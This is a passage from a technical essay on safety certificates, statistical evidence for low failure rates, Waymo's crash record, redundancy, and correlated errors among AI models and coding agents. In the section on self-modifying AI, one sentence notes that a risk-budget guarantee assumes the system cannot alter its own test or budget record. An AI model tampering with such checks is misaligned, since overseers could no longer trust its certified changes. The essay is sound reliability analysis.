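The schedules without an end date use at least half the budget on the first day. By day 1,000, they require the system to be about a million times safer than at the start. A machine with fixed noise and a fixed controller can't meet them, and one that wears out becomes less safe over time.

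Such an improvement may be possible if the noise can be reduced, because the mean exit time grows exponentially as the noise falls. In the linear system with a relaxation time of one second, the last schedule requires a margin of 6.0 standard deviations on day 1 and 8.0 on day 1,000. Reducing the standard deviation of the noise by 25% over that period would be enough. Better sensors or a better controller might achieve that once, but the requirement keeps rising. It would also be very hard to prove that the noise had fallen this far and that the model still held at eight standard deviations.

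Shrinking budgets work better for decisions than for physical risks. Wu, Yin and colleagues use them for AI systems that modify themselves. The budget limits the probability of ever adopting a change that doesn't improve a chosen score. Before adopting a change, the system compares the new version with the current one on fresh test cases. Every attempt, successful or not, uses part of the budget.

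The evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/εₙ. Suppose a change really improves the score by five percentage points, and the test should detect this 90% of the time. By the formula, about 11,400 comparisons are enough for the first attempt and 27,500 for the thousandth, although the allowed error is by then a million times smaller. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) similarly finds that the time between updates to a learned policy needs to grow only logarithmically as the safety requirement becomes stricter. Its criterion limits how often updates do harm, but not how much harm each one does.

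Without such a budget, mistakes accumulate quickly. Wu, Yin and colleagues simulated a program that repeatedly adjusted its own settings for numerical integration. When the program adopted every change that passed a quick screening test, 76.5% of runs included, within 40 rounds, at least one change that brought no improvement.

### Long-term safety from short checks

A controller that checks only the next moment is fast but may steer into a state from which it can't recover. Planning far ahead avoids this but can take too long. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, do the long calculation in advance. They calculate F(x), the probability of staying safe throughout a chosen window of time from state x. While the machine runs, the controller picks an input that satisfies

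expected rate of change of F ≥ −α(F − (1 − ε))

where α is a positive constant. This is the same kind of condition that a barrier function imposes on the distance to danger, but here it applies to the probability of staying safe. F may fall while it is above 1 − ε, but only slowly as it gets close. At 1 − ε, it must not be expected to fall any further.

In one test, the state started at 3 and had to stay above 1, but at 1.5 or below the controller had no effect and the state drifted towards the unsafe region. The target was a 90% probability of staying safe over a window of 10 time units. With the riskiest input each method allowed, three methods based on the distance to the boundary let the state drop to 1.5 or below, and their average probability of staying safe fell to zero. The new method kept it at about 80%, still below the target.

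If the window moves forward with time, the guarantee still covers only one window at a time. A system with exactly a 90% chance of surviving each window has a 0.003% chance of surviving 100 windows in a row. The proof also requires the controller to meet the condition at all times, which it can't do after a failure because F is zero everywhere outside the safe set and no small change in the state can raise it. Wang, Jing and colleagues also allow a window that ends at a fixed time, which suits a single mission better.

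### When safety can last forever

Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, prove that, under mild continuity conditions, the probability of staying in a closed, bounded safe set forever is zero from every starting state unless the set contains an *absorbing set*. An absorbing set is a group of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) similarly shows that, for a system with a controller, this probability is zero unless some control policy can keep the state in part of the safe set with certainty.

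In the first section's example, x stays between −0.9 and 0.9 when the noise is at most 0.9 and the input is 0, so this interval is an absorbing set. No such set exists when the noise is normally distributed.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) turns this into a method for systems with bounded disturbances. The method first finds a region that no allowed disturbance can push the system out of. It then computes a lower bound on the probability of reaching that region safely within a limited time, which is also a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. The designer must know the largest possible disturbance, but the method estimates how likely each size is from samples. Because the samples may be unrepresentative, the bound holds only with a stated confidence. A designer who draws new samples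 at every renewal takes that risk again each time, and needs a budget for that risk too.

Safety can also last forever if the disturbances fade as the system settles. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* that, for some systems, the risk after time T shrinks exponentially as T grows. They bound the risk up to a finite T, then add a tiny amount to cover all later times.

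A system with an unbounded safe set can also stay safe forever, because it can keep moving away from danger. Wang, Jing and colleagues' simplest test system has no upper limit. With no control input, it drifts upwards and has an 86% chance of never crossing the lower limit.

Infinite-horizon guarantees depend heavily on the model. Tkachev and Abate show that an arbitrarily small error can change the probability of staying safe forever from one to zero. Suppose a model leaves out a one-in-a-billion chance, at each step, of jumping to an unsafe state. At ten steps a second, the jump happens after about three years on average, and eventual failure is certain. Yet the probability of failure in any one hour rises by only about 0.004 percentage points. A bound over a finite period is therefore much less sensitive to small omissions, which is a good reason to prefer it even when an infinite-horizon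 guarantee seems possible.

### Updates, new tools and new surroundings

A certificate applies to a particular system in particular surroundings, and so does a record of safe operation. Weast argues that updating an automated car's software restarts its validation. For a car with a single sensing system, he considers a target of 100 million hours between failures. One car driving two hours a day would take 137,000 years to cover those hours. A million such cars would take 50 days, so a manufacturer with a fleet of that size would never accumulate enough hours on one version if it updated the software every month.

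Some updates leave part of the evidence valid. If an update changes only the route planner, the brakes' record still applies as long as the new planner doesn't use them harder. A safety filter allows larger changes, because its proof covers any controller whose inputs it checks. Engineers can replace the controller behind the filter without losing the certificate, but a change to the filter, the motors or the machine's weight requires a new certificate.

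The filter of Wang, Jing and colleagues is less independent of the controller if it calculates F for the current controller, because F then changes when the controller does. They can estimate the new F by importance sampling from simulations of the old controller. This estimate becomes unreliable if the new controller often takes actions that the old one rarely took, because a few simulations then get most of the weight.

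Retraining a model may change its behavior even in situations where its developers meant to keep it the same. *SafeAdapt* (2026) certifies a region of the model's parameters in advance and, if retraining moves the parameters outside that region, moves them back inside. In two simulated grid worlds, this preserved the safety guarantee on the original task while the agent learned a new task. Models retrained with softer penalties for change no longer met the safety constraints. The guarantee doesn't cover the new task, and it applies only within the range of situations in the demonstration data.

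Wu, Yin and colleagues likewise limit a certificate to the exact version that passed the test. Certifying one trained model doesn't certify the training procedure, which could produce a worse model next time. Their guarantee also assumes that the system can't alter the test or the record of the remaining budget.

A new tool or data format can change an AI agent's behaviour without any change to its model. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore retest agents with tool faults, with renamed or reordered data fields, and with reworded instructions. Each score is the success rate under the change divided by the original success rate, capped at 1. This ratio suits agents that fail often, but it can hide a large increase in a small risk. An agent whose failure rate rises from one task in 1,000 to one in 100 still scores 0.99.

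A change in surroundings invalidates a certificate only if it breaks one of the certificate's assumptions. The Freedman bound of Cosner and colleagues, for example, still holds in windier weather if the variance and the largest unexpected drop in the safety margin stay within the limits it assumes. An operating record has no such limits, so it is harder to tell which changes make it out of date.

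### Early expiry

A certificate should expire before its planned end if any of these things happens:

- The system is outside the certified starting set at renewal.
- A single disturbance exceeds the assumed maximum.
- The measured variance rises clearly above the assumed value.
- Someone changes a part, program, model or tool that the proof depends on.
- The system enters conditions that the certificate doesn't cover.
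- Failures or near misses happen more often than the bound allows.

Most of these triggers need only a simple check, but a rise in variance requires a choice of threshold. In the linear system with a margin of 6s, a standard deviation 10% above the estimate cuts the mean exit time by a factor of 20, so the alarm has to detect it. With 200 independent measurements, an alarm set at 10% would give a false warning in about one check in 40 and miss half of the 10% rises. With 2,000 measurements, an alarm set at 5% would give a false warning in roughly one check in 1,000 and catch more than 99% of the 10% rises. Collecting that many measurements takes longer, and if the variance has risen, the machine runs with an invalid certificate in the meantime.

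When a certificate expires early, the machine needs something safe to do. A mission certificate should therefore come with a second certificate that covers the time needed to stop safely and relies on weaker assumptions. For example, if strong wind ends the mission certificate, the stopping certificate has to hold in that wind.

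## How much evidence a failure-rate claim needs

A certificate can be wrong if its model is wrong, so engineers also want evidence from running the system itself. To show that a failure rate is very low, they need an enormous amount of this evidence, even if the system never fails while they run it.

### Testing without a failure

If a system fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is exp(−λt). To claim that the rate is below λ, testers need a test that a system with a rate of λ or more would probably fail. For 95% confidence, such a system must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

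exp(−λt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For 99% confidence, the test has to last 4.6/λ. The same numbers apply to equipment that acts on demand, with demands in place of hours. For example, it takes about 3,000 successful demands to show with 95% confidence that a valve fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies this rule to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. The last row of the table adds aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

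| Claim | Failure rate per hour below | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | Years for one unit, at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |
| Aviation, catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 |

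Ten thousand units running at once would collect three billion hours in 34 years.

When a design passes a test at 95% confidence, the probability that its failure rate is below λ can be far less than 95%. Suppose that, of every 100 designs tested, 99 have a failure rate of exactly λ and one never fails. About five of the 99 pass, along with the one that never fails, so only about 17% of the designs that pass have a rate below λ.

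A system that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of running for 3/λ hours without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it needs a rate 58 times lower than the limit. Testers can allow one failure if they extend the test to 4.7/λ hours, or two if they extend it to 6.3/λ.

### Which hours count

IEC 61508 doesn't set these limits for software, because it treats software failures as systematic rather than random. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers this distinction misleading. A faulty program fails every time it receives a particular input, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive, so engineers can describe its failures in service with a rate.

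The rule for failure-free testing works for software only under strict conditions, which Ladkin sets out:

- Future inputs must have the same distribution as those in the test.
- The time to the next failure must not depend on what the program did earlier.
- The records must include every failure, even one that another failure masked.
- Nothing unnoticed in the surroundings may have affected the results.

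A particular combination of inputs puts some programs into a maintenance mode, in which they stop performing their safety function. The developer's operating records would usually not include this mode. If a new application occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise the same as before.

In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

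Operating systems are especially hard to assess. A client may have recorded 100 million failure-free hours, more than three times what SIL 3 needs. But each run, from start-up to shutdown, involves a long sequence of inputs that has probably never occurred before, so the client can't show that future runs will resemble past ones. The conditions are easier to meet for a reactor protection system that returns to the same initial state after each demand.

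### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Testing one unit until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 units until the first failure would take 114 years. Even then, a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

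Developers might hope to save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a trend in which each fix divides the probability by about four.

At ten inputs a second, the target is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On this trend, developers would reach it after fixing 23 bugs, but the last of these would take 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures also assume that the trend continues until the failure probability is hundreds of billions of times lower than any in the data.

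Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A flight control system already receives at least ten inputs a second, so faster testing saves much less time.

Littlewood explains that debugging brings diminishing returns because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later ones take longer to find and matter less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have shown up only once in 5,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so he recommends that assessors of safety-critical software count only the failure-free time since the last fix.

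### Modest claims

Littlewood and Strigini made a parallel argument in 1993, using probabilities for the failure rate itself. They showed that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has only a 50% chance of surviving another t₀ hours. This follows if every failure rate seems equally likely before the test. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then

t₀/(t₀ + t)

For a ten-hour mission with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, t₀ must be ten billion hours, which matches Butler and Finelli's figure for the average wait for one failure.

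Both arguments concern what engineers can show before a system enters service. The system may still be that reliable, and Littlewood notes that some systems have achieved very high reliability in use.

Testing works well for less extreme claims. According to Littlewood, 4,600 failure-free demands give 99% confidence in a failure probability below 10⁻³ per demand, and 46,000 do the same for 10⁻⁴. Engineers ran a test of this kind on the protection software at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Experts had earlier assessed the software from its development, code analysis and other tests, and agreed that the evidence supported a claim of 10⁻³ but not the original requirement of 10⁻⁴. A review of the whole plant's safety then found that 10⁻³ was enough.

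### Averaging over an uncertain rate

A mean time to failure can be very misleading when engineers don't know the failure rate. Suppose a new system is equally likely to have a rate of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Its expected time to failure is

½ × 1,000 + ½ × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 500 million hours

The system's expected time to failure is 57,000 years, but it has a 50% chance of failing within its first 16 months. If it has the higher of its two possible failure rates, it will last only about 1,000 hours on average. The expected time is long almost entirely because the system might have the lower rate.

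Averaging the failure rates instead gives 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 2,000 hours. This average gives the correct risk for short missions, such as a 0.5% chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. It overstates the risk of long missions, because a system that survives its first year almost certainly has the lower rate.

With t₀ = 1 hour, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the survival curve 1/(1+t) from the first section, which has an infinite mean. An engineer who started with no information and saw one hour of operation without failure would therefore calculate an infinite mean time to failure.

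A short test can remove much of this uncertainty. If the system in the example runs for 10,000 hours without failing, the probability that it has the higher rate falls from 50% to about one in 22,000. The test is this effective only because the two rates are so far apart. A system with a rate of 10⁻⁶ would pass the same test 99% of the time, so the test barely helps distinguish 10⁻⁶ from 10⁻⁹.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

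The result of a Bayesian calculation depends on the *prior*, which describes how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. If the test produces few or no failures, the prior can largely determine the result. An assessor may have good reason to be 90% confident that a car meets its safety goal, but no basis for assigning a probability to every possible failure rate.

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, the assessor then uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this method to automated cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

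Let ε be the developer's goal for the probability of a fatal accident per mile, θ the assessor's prior confidence that the car meets this goal, and p the higher limit that the assessor wants to claim. After n miles without a fatality, the worst prior has only two possible rates:

- With probability θ, the rate is exactly ε. Among cars that meet the goal, this one is the least likely to have a clean record.
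- With probability 1 − θ, the rate is just above p. Among cars that break the claimed limit, this one is the most likely to have a clean record.

The confidence that the rate is below p is then

θ exp(−εn) / (θ exp(−εn) + (1 − θ) exp(−pn))

The example sets p to the 2013 US fatality rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and sets the goal ε 100 times lower. With θ = 0.9 and n = 69 million miles, the first term is 0.893 and the second is 0.047, so the confidence is 95%.

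| Method | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Failure-free testing rule | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 50% prior confidence | 273 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 476 million |

Most of the confidence comes from the 90% belief, which needs its own evidence, because driving only has to raise the confidence from 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the car safely and is easier to verify than the main software. They also show that, under these beliefs, no amount of fatality-free driving can support a claim stricter than ε. The miles also don't count fully toward an updated car. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one still needs another 19 million miles.

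With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the total distance required by the Bayesian formula to about 1.6 billion miles, 22 times the distance needed with no deaths. The failure-free rule, extended to allow one fatality, requires 435 million miles. The Bayesian figure is so high because Zhao and colleagues let the fatality rate be as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A sceptic could have believed that any car that met the goal would be that safe, in which case a death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

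### Correlated tests

These calculations assume that each test or mile is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if the assessor isn't sure of this. Failures may cluster, for example because bad weather makes a car's software fail many times in a row.

In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to claim that it fails on at most one in 10,000. The table shows the worst-case confidence in that claim if the assessor assumes that failures are independent, and if the assessor allows a 1% chance that they cluster.

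| Failure-free tests | Independence assumed | 1% chance of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

If the analysis allows for clustered failures, more successful tests eventually lower confidence in the claim. In the extreme case, either every test fails or every test passes. A system that exceeds the claimed limit could then pass a million tests almost as easily as one. A system with independent failures at a rate of one in 100,000 would have only a 0.005% chance of passing them all, so clustering becomes the more likely explanation for a million passes.

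This collapse is a worst case that arises because the method assumes a good system only just meets its goal. If the assessor has some confidence that the system has no faults, successful tests can't lower confidence in the system, but the remaining doubt limits how far it can rise. For example, with 70% confidence that the system has no faults and a 10% chance of clustering, confidence in the system never exceeds 87.5%.

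A perfect record may also mean that the tests were too easy or that the procedure for checking results missed failures. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to rule out these explanations with other evidence instead of just running more tests. A few failures can even help, because a mixture of passes and failures shows that the tests aren't perfectly correlated.

### Missing details in operating records

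Records may also leave out what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether an automated car's planned action is safe. The monitor can fail by stopping a safe action or by allowing a dangerous one.

Knowing which kind of failure occurred makes no difference if the monitor never fails, but it can matter a great deal after one failure. Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. An assessor who doesn't know which kind of failure it was needs about 9 billion more correct decisions to regain the earlier 95% confidence. An assessor who knows, and who assumes a tiny minimum probability for each kind, needs about 10 trillion more. If that assessor assumes a minimum only for the two kinds combined, no number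 of correct decisions is enough.

A failure-rate claim can need more evidence when the records show what kind of mistake the monitor made. A sceptic may believe that a good monitor would almost never make one particular kind of mistake, so a record of that mistake counts heavily against the monitor. If the record shows only "one failure", the assessor can't see this and can be too optimistic, even when using a method designed to be cautious. The requirement of infinite evidence comes from a very weak starting assumption. Evidence about how often similar monitors make each kind of mistake could strengthen that assumption.

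### What Waymo's record can settle

Waymo, which runs automated taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The last column is derived from Waymo's published figures.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate number of Waymo crashes |
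|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 |

The first two differences are far too large to be due to chance. They also don't depend on Waymo's decision to raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

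The record is also large enough to show that Waymo has fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would. It contains three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, which would still be an 85% reduction. But a single city may have too few miles to support the comparison. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the distance Waymo drove there, so Waymo's count of zero could easily be luck.

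Independent research agrees that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but not always on how much less. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports Insurance Institute for Highway Safety findings that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90%, but it counts only crashes with injuries.

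These results apply only to the places where the cars have driven. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped, and Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways. The record also combines many software versions, so it doesn't measure the failure rate of the latest one.

A lower rate of fatal accidents is much harder to show. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal accidents in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no fatal accidents, Waymo would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed for 95% confidence that its rate is lower. With one, the evidence would be weak, because drivers at the human rate would have a 21% chance of doing at least as well. Waymo's main results also don't separate deaths from serious injuries, and a fair comparison would need a different benchmark because the national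 rate includes rural roads and freeways.

Current mileage is far too low to verify stricter targets. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. To show that it meets this limit, a fleet averaging 20 miles per hour would have to drive 60 billion miles without a death, about 220 times Waymo's total.

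## Redundancy and the assumption of independent failures

Very few developers can collect three billion failure-free hours, but many could collect 30,000, and redundancy seems to make 30,000 enough. A redundant machine has two or more channels that can each do the same job, and it fails only if several fail together. If the channels fail independently, developers can test each one to a modest level and calculate a far lower failure rate for the whole machine.

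### Two claims for automated driving

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three sensing subsystems that each judge whether a situation is dangerous, with the majority deciding. A subsystem can miss a real danger or report one that isn't there, and each kind of error has a probability of at most p. For any two subsystems, they assume that

P(both make the same kind of error) ≤ c × p²

where c is 1 if the errors are independent. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error, so the majority is wrong with probability at most 6cp². With c = 1, a p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ brings this down to 10⁻⁹. They conclude that developers need about 10⁵ examples to test each subsystem, instead of 10⁹.

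The assumption about c is stronger than it looks, because even a small overlap in errors can make c large. Suppose each subsystem errs on one example in 100,000, and any two of them share 1% of their errors. Any two then err together with probability 10⁻⁷, while p² is 10⁻¹⁰, so c is about 1,000. The bound on a wrong decision rises from 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 6 × 10⁻⁷.

Weast makes a similar claim for a car with two sensing systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. Either can drive the car safely alone. To reach his goal of ten million hours between failures, he requires only 10,000 hours between failures from each system. A hundred cars driving two hours a day could test one system to that level, with 95% confidence, in about five months. Weast then multiplies the two failure rates, each 10⁻⁴ per hour, and gets 100 million hours between joint failures.

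### Why hourly rates can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying 10⁻⁴ per hour by 10⁻⁴ per hour gives 10⁻⁸ per hour squared, which isn't a failure rate. The result also depends on the unit of time. Each rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per minute, and multiplying the rates in that unit gives a joint rate equivalent to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, 60 times lower than Weast's figure.

The calculation also needs the length of each failure. Let the channels fail at rates λ₁ and λ₂, with failures that last d₁ and d₂ on average. Channel 2 is down for a fraction λ₂d₂ of the time, so channel 1 fails during one of its failures at a rate of λ₁ × λ₂d₂. The opposite order has a rate of λ₂ × λ₁d₁. Adding them gives

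joint failure rate = λ₁ × λ₂ × (d₁ + d₂)

This holds if the failures are independent and each channel works nearly all the time. The table uses 10⁻⁴ per hour for both channels.

| Length of failures | Joint failures per hour | Mean time between joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| One second in both channels | 5.6 × 10⁻¹² | 180 billion hours |
| One second in one, one hour in the other | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |
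| One hour in both | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50 million hours |
| One day in both | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 million hours |

Weast's figure is correct only if the durations of the two failures add up to one hour. His goal of ten million hours allows them to add up to ten hours. A camera that loses sight of a car for a few frames is well within that limit, but mud on a lens could stay all day. Latent failures are the most dangerous because they last until someone checks for them.

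Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues multiply probabilities, which is valid, but the length of each example also matters. If each example is an hour of driving, their method counts two errors half an hour apart as a joint failure, which is cautious when errors are brief.

### Common causes

A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several supposedly independent parts, such as a power cut that shuts down both the cameras and the radar. Suppose each channel fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour and 1% of those failures have a shared cause. The joint failure rate is then at least

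0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is one joint failure every million hours, ten times more often than Weast's goal allows. The rate is 50 times what it would be if failures were independent and lasted an hour each, and 180,000 times what it would be if they lasted a second. Repairing channels faster barely lowers it, and adding a third channel barely lowers it either if the same event disables all three. If developers make each channel ten times more reliable, joint failures from independent causes become 100 times rarer, but those from a shared cause become only ten times rarer if they still make up 1% of each channel's failures.

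Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, express the same problem as a correlation, ρ, between the errors of two channels. If each errs with a small probability p,

P(both err) ≈ ρp + p²

With p = 10⁻⁴ and a correlation of only 0.01, the second channel makes the machine about 100 times safer, instead of 10,000 times.

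They also show that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. For example, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a channel's failures are shared, testers need about 300 failures of that channel, none of them shared. If the channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, that takes about three million hours. The same hours without a joint failure would show directly, with the same confidence, that the joint failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour.

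### Programs written separately

Engineers have tried to protect software in the same way. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing per run. If the versions fail independently, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

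John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of the assumption in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

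Programmers who never speak to each other can still write versions that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in a million, but here both fail on one in 10,000.

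Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments can detect joint failures only if the programs are fairly unreliable. Suppose each version has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A century of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. So although experiments can disprove independence for mediocre programs, they can't establish it for excellent ones.

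Another objection is that redundancy can be worthwhile even if failures are correlated. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found support for both sides when they repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected from independent failures. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

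Voting still helped, reducing the average number of inputs that caused a failure from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which two others could usually outvote. If the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been about 0.3 inputs, less than 1/400 of the actual figure.

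Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the average chance of a fully correct result from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, so an average over ordinary inputs may overstate how much redundancy protects in rare conditions.

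### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate between small neural networks that classify images. Pairs trained on the same images had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images lowered this to between 0.57 and 0.66, while changing the network's design made almost no difference. Networks that saw the same three-dimensional digit from different angles had an average correlation of about 0.25, but even that limits the benefit of a second channel to a factor of four.

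They also trained pairs of networks to avoid each other's mistakes. Strong pressure to differ brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. The results show that developers can't assume independence, but they don't show what the correlation would be in a real car, because these networks were much simpler and less accurate than a car's sensing system.

Large language models share many errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. A check that compares two models' answers would miss these shared errors. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even from different companies. Nogueira and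 colleagues found the opposite in code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. The two studies measure different things, since programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random guessing is a lenient baseline for judging how often models share errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' errors on the same questions. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, they still found more shared errors than chance would produce. They also used a compression program, which detects repeated patterns in text, to compare the models' writing. The excess of shared errors was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most as for the most similar pairs. This could help developers choose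 a second model, although Tieman and Markou didn't test whether dissimilar pairs work better together.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a mistake shared by several models often won the vote. *ClinEdge* (2026) reports a similar pattern among seven medical AI systems. In nine of 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. All seven also missed a second fracture on a hip X-ray. The cases are deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary practice.

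The correlation is even higher for forecasts, though harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves. If two good forecasters both give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both have large errors in the same direction, though neither has made a mistake. The human range also comes from earlier research, not from the same questions.

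Agreement between models can still be good evidence in some subjects. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used four models from different families. They were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, which gives 95% confidence that the rate of unanimous error is below about 0.6%. On 198 difficult science questions, they were marked unanimously wrong six times, but two of those were grading mistakes. In the other four, the models shared a misconception or left out the same detail, so asking a fifth model might not have helped.

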